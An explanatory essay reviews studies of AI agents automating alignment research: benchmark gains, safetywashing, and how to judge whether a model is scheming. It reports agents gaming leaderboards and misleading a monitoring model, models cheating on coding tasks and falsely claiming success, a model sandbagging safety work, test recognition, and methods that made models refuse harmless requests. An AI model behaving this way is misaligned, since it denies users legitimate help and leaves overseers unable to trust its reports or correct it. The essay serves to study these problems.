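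But the study doesn't show that generating ideas has stopped being a problem. A few vague phrases from a person raised the PGR from about 0.7 to 0.97. That is very little human work, and the August results suggest newer agents may not need it on familiar problems. On an unfamiliar problem, a person may still have to think of a direction that no copy of the model produces.

The researchers also chose a problem that already had a good metric, which Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation". For most alignment problems, evaluation was arguably already the bottleneck before anyone used agents.

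### Progress on supervision, or only a higher score?

The best evidence of real progress is the method that worked on all three datasets. The agents developed it on chat data alone, so its PGR of 0.94 on maths is unlikely to come from quirks of that data. This result shows that a student's own knowledge can correct a weak teacher's mistakes on more than one kind of task. The increase from 0.23 to 0.97 on chat is weaker evidence, because the agents had optimised against that test for 800 hours. The disqualified entries are useful only as a warning about the tests.

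It is less clear whether the method would help people supervise a model smarter than they are. Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem, and both apply here. A language model's training data is full of human judgements, so the student has probably seen people explain why one reply is better than another. The agents' methods work largely by drawing out such knowledge. On questions that no human can answer, a model's knowledge may be much harder to draw out.

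The other difference is that the student in this experiment may not easily imitate its teacher's errors, because it has had little reason to learn how a half-billion-parameter model goes wrong. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human errors, so training on human labels could teach them to reproduce what people would say instead of what is true. A method could recover nearly the whole gap between two Qwen models without being tested on this problem.

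The agents found a promising candidate for supervising stronger models, but the study doesn't yet show more than that. Anthropic could learn a good deal by trying the 0.97 method itself on a production model, with a better way of asking for the model's preferences. If it works there and on other tasks, Anthropic hopes to use such methods to train agents to judge fuzzier questions about research, such as whether a project is well scoped.

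## Testing whether benchmark gains reach beyond the benchmarks

When agents spend days raising a benchmark score, the simplest way to check whether the model has really improved is to test it on something the agents never saw. The April team could do this only afterwards, by applying finished methods to other datasets. Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study of ten known alignment failures included this kind of test from the start.

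### The loop and its benchmarks

Each failure had a narrow definition and a small open model that showed it. Deception, for example, meant saying something under pressure that the model "knows" is false, and the model to be fixed was Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The largest model used for any of the failures had seven billion.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before getting any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the trained model to a separate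 evaluator. A run lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods.

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the score on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and the untrained model's scores, but never saw the questions. Each benchmark tested the failure in a different way. For jailbreaks, one added an adversarial string of text to a harmful request, another put the request in a role-play, and a third reworded it.

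Another benchmark was held out. The agents' instructions did not identify it, and file permissions stopped the agents from reading it. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, the held-out benchmark tested the model in a new setting where it had to use tools.

Three more benchmarks tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. The evaluator disqualified a method if the model became clearly worse at any of them, because a model can easily be made safer by making it useless.

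This last check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points because each benchmark had a few hundred questions. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check therefore rules out a collapse in ability, but a developer would probably not accept losses of this size in a product.

### Headroom closed

The study's main measure is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closes:

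headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

This measure works like the PGR of the April study, with a perfect score in place of the ceiling. For example, one hallucination benchmark measures how often a model's answers are faithful to a source document. The untrained model scored 0.577. If training raised that to 0.80, the method would have closed 0.223 of the 0.423 gap to a perfect score, or 53 percent.

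The evaluator combines the benchmarks for a failure by taking the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 54 percent but the geometric mean is 19 percent. If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing just one benchmark. In a restricted run on sycophancy, for instance, the best method closed 41 percent of the gap on one benchmark but 1.5 percent on another, and scored 6 percent overall.

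### What carried over

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted when Chen and colleagues then applied methods from near the top of each leaderboard to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure.

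The Petri result is the least exposed of these to selection bias, because nobody used Petri to choose anything. The researchers had used the held-out scores to choose which leading method to test further, so the larger-model results on the same benchmarks may look slightly too good.

The held-out benchmarks were also fairly similar to the ones the agents optimised. The researchers required each to test the same mechanism, so they tested a fix for lying under pressure on new kinds of pressure but not, for example, on a direct instruction to lie. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents had already optimised on. This is a sensible way to test whether a fix works on new examples of a known failure, but it provides little evidence about a different failure with the same name.

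For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from further down the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than a mid-ranked one, and the lowest-ranked method was worse than no training, even though its benchmark score had risen slightly.

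One possible explanation is that the benchmarks can't distinguish good methods from very good ones, in which case running more agents won't help until somebody adds better benchmarks. Another is that models this small, trained for 30 minutes, can't get much safer, in which case the money would be better spent on larger models and longer training. A third is that gains continue, but slowly. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per failure, too few to tell which explanation is right.

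### Optimising a single benchmark

The researchers also checked whether using several benchmarks was necessary. They had one team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, where its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12 percent.

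A larger trial on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark per team, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but when the researchers tested the three winning methods on benchmarks the teams had not used, the average change was close to zero.

The agents also found that refusing more requests raises a jailbreak score. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for the methods that didn't. In the worst case in this trial, the model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests. The researchers checked separately for excessive refusals and rejected the methods that caused them.

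The same problem appeared when twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on the combined measure but made the model refuse too much, and the best acceptable attempt reached 21.6. Reducing some failures often made others slightly worse. For example, 135 of the 340 scored attempts made the model somewhat more likely to give harmful help, but only two made any of the ten failures significantly worse. The larger problem was that the model became less likely to help with harmless requests. In a parallel run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best acceptable method after about three days, and another 80 hours and 112 attempts produced nothing better.

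These results suggest that adding agents to one benchmark can be worse than useless, because it produces a high score that somebody has to discount. Adding benchmarks looks more useful, but people have to build and check them. For each benchmark in the August study, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand. They confirmed that the answers were correct and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the test.

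### The comparison with people

For a human baseline, the study team recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the study team implemented them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working that long cost less, excluding GPUs, than the $150 the team paid a researcher for one hour.

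But the people had to write down a complete method without seeing any results, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would overstate that method's true performance by about 8 points. Scoring the winner again on new training runs and new questions would remove most of this bias.

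Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers' methods averaged 20 percent. That compares the agents' best methods with an average human one. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, and both had the same central idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. So the experts could find roughly the right approach in a day without running anything, and the agents' advantage was in refining it. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

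Human starting ideas had not helped the jailbreak teams, and they made little difference in a larger trial across seven failures, where 30 runs that each began with one human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. Human ideas still mattered, because every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

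### Cheating

A monitoring model searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun, and none became a reported result.

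That is reassuring about this study but weaker evidence about future ones, because these agents mostly wrote down what they were doing and weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Catching the reruns also doesn't remove the bias from keeping the best of many legitimate but noisy scores.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The earlier trials all used a strong model to fix much weaker ones. If developers want today's models to align their successors, the agent will have to be weaker than the model it trains. In a further trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. To keep each attempt quick, they let the agent write training data but not change the training method.

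Over about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

A model trained by one of similar ability came close to the released version with very little data, which is impressive. But the agent was optimising the Petri score, so the 65 percent is like a score on a hill-climbing benchmark rather than a held-out one. Anthropic's full training also has to cover behaviour outside these ten failures, so the 72 percent reflects only part of what it achieves. And Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 on a general capability index compared with 158. The trial would be more convincing with a wider capability gap and an audit that the agent hadn't optimised for.

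### Failures that the loop can't reach

Agents can only improve scores on benchmarks that exist. Some failures are too new to have tests, and others seem too rare or minor in current models to be worth testing but could become dangerous in stronger ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from records of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. The study includes neither, and both would need a way to tell whether the predicted failures are the ones that matter.

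Other failures may take days to appear, for example when an agent works on a long project. In the August runs, five agents produced about 150 scored methods, or 30 successive rounds each. If every round required three days of observation, 30 rounds would take three months, however many agents were used. This waiting is a serial part of the work that involves hardly any conceptual thinking. The researchers worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

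They also didn't test whether the gains persist after heavy training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before adding such a method early in training.

The claims became more modest between versions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. The later paper drops "reliably" from its title, adds "well-characterized", and refers to benchmarks specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks. For work without such benchmarks, the researchers warn of the undetected errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes.

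### A proposal for more measurable tasks

If agents are good at raising benchmark scores, one response is to give them more benchmarks that are worth improving on. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a short post from November, argues that safety research needs a large, widely used benchmark. AI companies already measure how well their models do capabilities research, but existing safety benchmarks cover only particular skills, such as auditing a model for hidden faults. The new benchmark's tasks could include auditing games, resisting jailbreaks and improving small models through further training.

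Such a benchmark would help researchers decide which tasks to give to which model, and might lead companies to compete to build the best assistant for safety research. It might also reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. People would still have to decide which metrics matter and judge whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

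The proposal would make extra agents more useful, since a shortage of good tasks is one reason additional runs stop helping. But when companies compete on a leaderboard, the whole industry optimises for its tasks. The organisers would need to keep some tasks private, replace them regularly, and check that high-scoring models also help with research outside the benchmark. Sandbagging is a particular difficulty because a model that recognises the benchmark could do its best there and hold back in real work.

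frmsaul accepts that better safety research can also speed up capabilities, but expects the extra effect to be small because so much talent and money already goes into capabilities.

### When a safety score measures capability

A benchmark can also be misleading without anyone optimising against it, if smarter models do better on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this using 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each model, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

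ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, and TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was lower, at 0.68, so these safety benchmarks were hardly distinct from them. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A company could therefore report better "safety" scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The researchers called this safetywashing.

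On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more sycophantic (−0.67) and scored lower on MACHIAVELLI (−0.50), a set of text games that tests for harmful and power-seeking choices. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability more than tests of how it behaves, but warned against relying on that distinction without measuring. Some scores can also fall as models improve because more capable models are able to do more harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could help design a weapon in ways that GPT-2 couldn't.

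The critique applies mainly to comparisons between models. The August study compared each trained model with its own untrained version, and general knowledge scores barely rose, so increased capability probably doesn't explain the gains. The critique still matters for choosing what agents should work on. If the next model will probably fix a problem anyway, agents may be more useful working on one that gets worse with scale. But a correlation among past models doesn't guarantee that the next model will fix the problem, and people may need the fix before that model arrives.

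In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often give conflicting results. Within groups labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, many correlations were near zero or negative. This may mean that the tests are poor, or that a word like "bias" covers several things.

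They also confirmed that scores on some safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias measure that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong through prejudice or through poor reasoning.

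Two benchmarks that both used an AI judge were more likely to rank models similarly than two benchmarks about the same subject. Petri and some of the benchmarks in the August study use AI judges, so a method that taught a model to please such judges could appear to generalise. A held-out test with a different kind of scoring would help rule this out.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions is safe. The headline measure combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. It would catch every unsafe record, and 53 percent of its warnings would be correct because that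 is the share of records that are unsafe.

The link with capability also depended on how they scored the same answers. The headline measure correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. So whether a benchmark appears to track capability may depend on which measure a company reports.

Model rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that it also found little agreement among the four it compared.

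They nearly drew a false conclusion themselves. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven models had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Published correlations based on a handful of models therefore deserve little weight.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

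1. Did the gain appear on a test that nobody used to develop or select the method?
2. How far does that test differ from the others in its scenarios, format and scoring?
3. How many attempts did the winner come from, and did anyone score it again on fresh runs and questions?
4. What would a model score by refusing everything, always giving the same answer or failing at the task?
5. Did the model become less helpful or better at recognising tests, and how large a change could the checks have missed?
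6. If the comparison is between different models, would greater capability alone explain the result?
7. Does the method still work on a larger model, and after further training on other tasks?

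## Combining many results into one judgement of safety

Passing every check on that list shows only that a training fix has made one failure rarer. Before releasing a model, or giving it research to do, a developer has to judge the model as a whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call this judgement an overall safety assessment. It uses many results to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It might be a safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. A useful assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that if developers put the risk at 1 percent for each of a hundred models, about one of them turns out to be scheming.

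Agents can supply thousands of results for such an assessment. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every result is correct.

### Errors that nobody notices

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps people align and assess the next. The plan could fail because agents sabotage it. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then the developers at least know they have failed. The paper is about a worse outcome, in which people and agents wrongly believe they have succeeded.

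Since the most direct tests of a powerful model are too dangerous to run, researchers use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about whether the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but they are much less reliable at others. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, wrongly accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether.

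Physicists corrected that mistake because experiments eventually exposed it, but an overoptimistic safety assessment might not be discovered until after a developer has deployed the model.

People make such errors without any help from AI, but the paper gives five reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
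- Agents make mistakes that no human colleague would. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong about the same things.
- A larger body of research contains more hidden connections, and reviewers have less time for each part of it.
- Agents may eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow.

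The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Several studies have measured shared errors between models, but the claim about human approval rests mainly on argument. People caught most of the current errors that the paper gives as examples. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Those cases were easy to recognise because the testers knew that no honest solution existed.

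### Ten papers with one assumption

People can also make errors when they combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, a theory in which training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value as evidence.

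The paper puts no numbers on this, so the following ones are invented for illustration. Suppose the odds of scheming are 1 to 4 before anyone reads the papers, which is a 20 percent chance. Each paper comes out reassuring with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, so a reassuring paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results leave

odds = 1/4 × (0.4/0.8)¹⁰ = 1/4,096

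or a chance of about 0.02 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case every paper reassures with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is scheming. The odds become

odds = 1/4 × (0.9 × (0.4/0.8)¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

which is a chance of about 2.5 percent, or a hundred times as much.

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% doubt about a shared assumption |
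|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

More papers shrink only the part of the formula that depends on the assumption being right, and the 0.1 does not change. A single study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 10 to 5 percent would lower the chance of scheming to about 1.2 percent, which no number of further papers could do.

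Long runs of good results can even be a bad sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how likely a suspect is to be guilty when every witness picks them from a police line-up. Suppose the odds of guilt start out even, and 1 percent of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Then no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees makes it more likely that the line-up was badly run, and guilt becomes less certain.

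The same could happen if the model recognises safety tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In the invented example, suppose a wrong assumption makes papers give reassuring results 95 percent of the time instead of 80. The chance of scheming falls to 5.5 percent after five reassuring papers, but rises to 8.7 percent after ten and 16 percent after twenty. Papers this fallible should sometimes give an unfavourable result even for a safe model, so an unbroken run of reassuring results is a reason to look for a shared fault.

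These figures depend heavily on the 10 percent, which nobody knows how to measure for a real set of papers. They also assume that the papers provide no evidence when the assumption fails. If a scheming model would then produce a reassuring paper 70 percent of the time rather than 80, ten papers would leave a 0.7 percent chance that the model is scheming, and more papers would lower it further.

One reader of the paper recalled a case of the same mistake in finance. Before 2008, analysts pricing bundles of loans used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how often the loans would default together. Each model fitted its data, but the combined position was disastrous. More data from the same years would not have revealed the problem.

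### When reading takes longer than research

Reviewing results breaks Gustafson's assumption of a constant serial part if people have to read everything the agents produce.

Take the team that divides each month equally between conceptual work and experiments. With N agents it does N times as many experiments in the same half-month. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each agent's output adds 1 percent of a month to the reading. The team then does 0.5 + 0.5N units of work in 1 + 0.01N months, so

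work per month = (0.5 + 0.5N) / (1 + 0.01N)

With 100 agents this is about 25, half of what Gustafson's formula gives. With 1,000 agents it is about 45, and it never exceeds 50 however many agents are added. Halving the time it takes to read each result would double that limit.

Reviewers who look for shared assumptions have a harder job because they have to compare results with one another. Ten papers make 45 pairs, and 1,601 papers make almost 1.3 million. If comparisons added 0.0001N² months, output would peak at about 17 with a hundred agents, and a thousand agents would get slightly less done than ten. Comparing pairs may not be enough, since Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do.

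In the August study of known alignment failures, Chen and colleagues required agents to write up their methods because the agents produced far more than people could check by rerunning them. The study yielded 1,601 write-ups. An abridged example has about 400 words. If a researcher needs ten minutes for each, which is only a guess, reading them all would take 267 hours, or almost seven working weeks. At half an hour each, with a look at the code, it would take 800 hours. A team of five agents wrote about 150 in 48 hours, and one person would need 75 hours to read those at half an hour each.

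Nobody had to read all the results, because the aim was to find one good method per failure and the leaderboard filtered out the rest. This shortcut doesn't work for a safety assessment. One awkward result among a thousand reassuring ones may be the most important evidence, and people need to know about the failed attempts to judge how impressive the successes are.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers respond when the number of papers grows but their attention stays fixed. They can ignore, check or trust each paper. As papers become easier to write, readers check fewer authors' work, until they simply believe authors above a certain reputation and ignore everyone else. The share of papers that anyone has checked approaches zero. An alignment team might similarly come to trust whatever its best agent produces because that agent's earlier work was good. In Kuhle's model,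 the trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, so a team that can afford more agents should consider how to make their work quicker to check.

One researcher who commented on the paper has been building an interface for this. It shows the hypothesis behind each study and lets a reviewer repeat the study with one click. It also lists the assumptions and datasets that studies share, so a fault in one dataset immediately casts doubt on every study that used it. So far the researcher has not found a version good enough to replace their usual way of working.

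### Varying the agents and the methods

An obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this helps by having nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, or contradicts it. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, their votes carry as much information as

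k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

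The number may not apply to judgements about alignment, because the right answer was whatever most of a hundred people had chosen, and some sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree. But other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model misread a teammate together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removed some of this correlation, but all of them still struggled with the same hard cases.

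Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit can be so small. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20 percent, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. They then share an error on 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while lowering both error rates to 15 percent instead reduces it to 6.8 percent. In experiments with 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Shared errors rose slightly when the experiments used a different method to read the models' verdicts from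 their internal activity. A developer choosing a model to check another's work should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases in which both models confidently accept only the false claim, because these look the same as agreement on the truth. An assessment built on a mistaken theory would probably also look like agreement on the truth, since its papers would be consistent with one another.

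Varying the methods may help more, because it reduces the reliance on a single shared assumption. In the invented example, suppose five of the ten papers rest on one assumption and five on another, each with its own 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of scheming then falls from 2.5 to 0.4 percent with the same number of papers. But if one assumption being wrong raises the chance that the other is wrong to 50 percent, the chance of scheming falls only to 1.3 percent. Even methods as different as an interpretability study and a behavioural test may both assume, for instance, that the model doesn't know anyone is studying it.

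### Fewer results to combine

Evidence is easier to combine when there are fewer pieces of it, and there would be nothing to combine if a single experiment could settle whether a model was scheming. In the example, a reassuring result from one test would be stronger evidence than six of the ordinary papers if the test gave that result with probability 0.8 for a safe model and 0.008 for a scheming one. But such tests tend to be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Someone training an AI to make money can have it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, then run a company. Each step teaches them more, and the main risk is losing money. The equivalent steps in alignment end with giving a powerful model the chance to take control.

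A safer approach would be to run all ten methods on models that researchers have trained to scheme, and count how often the methods fail together. This would replace the invented 10 percent with a measurement, but only for the kinds of scheming that people know how to train into a model.

A team could also have an agent pick out the most important papers for people to read. Bowkis and colleagues object that people would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance, which is hard to check. A test on the scientific literature suggests this is a weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Experts had classed 18 of the mentions as substantial and 84 as passing. All three tools recognised the 18, but they also classed 40 to 79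 percent of the passing mentions as substantial. A reading list of 18 articles would have grown to between 52 and 84. Two experts found the tools' summaries of the literature largely accurate but not very insightful.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious method called compactification. An agent would produce a few new pieces of research that capture what the whole collection showed, rather than selecting or summarising existing papers. A separate agent would read only this new research and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The condensed version would be scored on how accurate these predictions were, and developers could train agents to improve this score. People could then examine a handful of results more carefully than they could examine a thousand.

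Nobody has shown that condensing the papers this way works, and the score measures how faithful the condensed version is to the originals, not whether they are true. If the original papers share a false assumption, a perfect condensed version will lead to the same false conclusions. It might still make the assumption easier to spot, because reviewers could read three papers carefully instead of skimming a thousand.

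Kuhle shows that even a faithful summary can be badly wrong. Suppose a summary reports the majority view, and careful independent papers are right 80 percent of the time. If more than 37.5 percent of all papers repeat one AI's wrong answer, the correct papers are no longer a majority. Using the same AI to review papers lowers this threshold if it tends to reject those that disagree with it, because when the AI is wrong, those are the papers that could have corrected it. A good summary would weigh evidence instead of counting papers, but its writer would have to identify the copies to discount them.

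### Help with judgements people can't make alone

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise work too difficult for them to judge unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate between two AIs, for example, a person may only have to judge the one step on which the AIs disagree.

Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions. First, some of the smaller questions remain fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Second, the answers have to be combined. This is straightforward when the argument is a chain of deductions, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody has mapped. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw such dependencies as a network and calculate with it, much as the ten-paper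 example does with a single shared assumption, but a network can include only the assumptions that somebody has thought of.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler debate protocol with guarantees that hold in the worst case, whereas the previous protocol worked only on average. The guarantees cover problems that are sufficiently stable, which roughly means that small mistakes in judging the parts don't change the overall answer much. The ten-paper example suggests that safety assessments may not be stable enough, because a 10 percent doubt about one assumption made the risk a hundred times larger.

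It is also unclear who should judge the debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a benefit only for human judges, which would leave people with a lot of judging to do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging, but notes that some earlier gains came from debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't see, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could read it. Reviewers of alignment research are usually in that position, since they already have all the papers and need help deciding what they imply.

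### Replies to the argument

In reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues call the repair of known failures "comparatively safe to automate". Benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works, they argue, so there is no open-ended human judgement for agents to mislead. This seems right for the choice between two fixes, because the score doesn't depend on whether an agent understands why its method works.

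But even after agents have used fixed benchmarks to reduce ten failures, someone still has to judge from the ten scores how safe the model is as a whole. A capable scheming model could do well on all ten. Chen and colleagues accept that their benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment.

Another reply comes from a reader who expects researchers to know that some AI-written work is bad, but not which, and so to believe all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones, and the harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. In the ten-paper example, a sensible developer would stop at 2.5 percent and gain almost nothing from the next ninety papers. This is plausible for a careful team with time to think, but a company with a release date and a hundred favourable results has a strong incentive to discount them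 too little.

Some people also find frequent model releases reassuring, since each model is then only a little more capable than the last. Errors in an assessment might show up as small failures before they could cause large ones. That would help with faults that grow gradually, but a scheming model would have a reason to avoid small failures until a large one was worth the risk.

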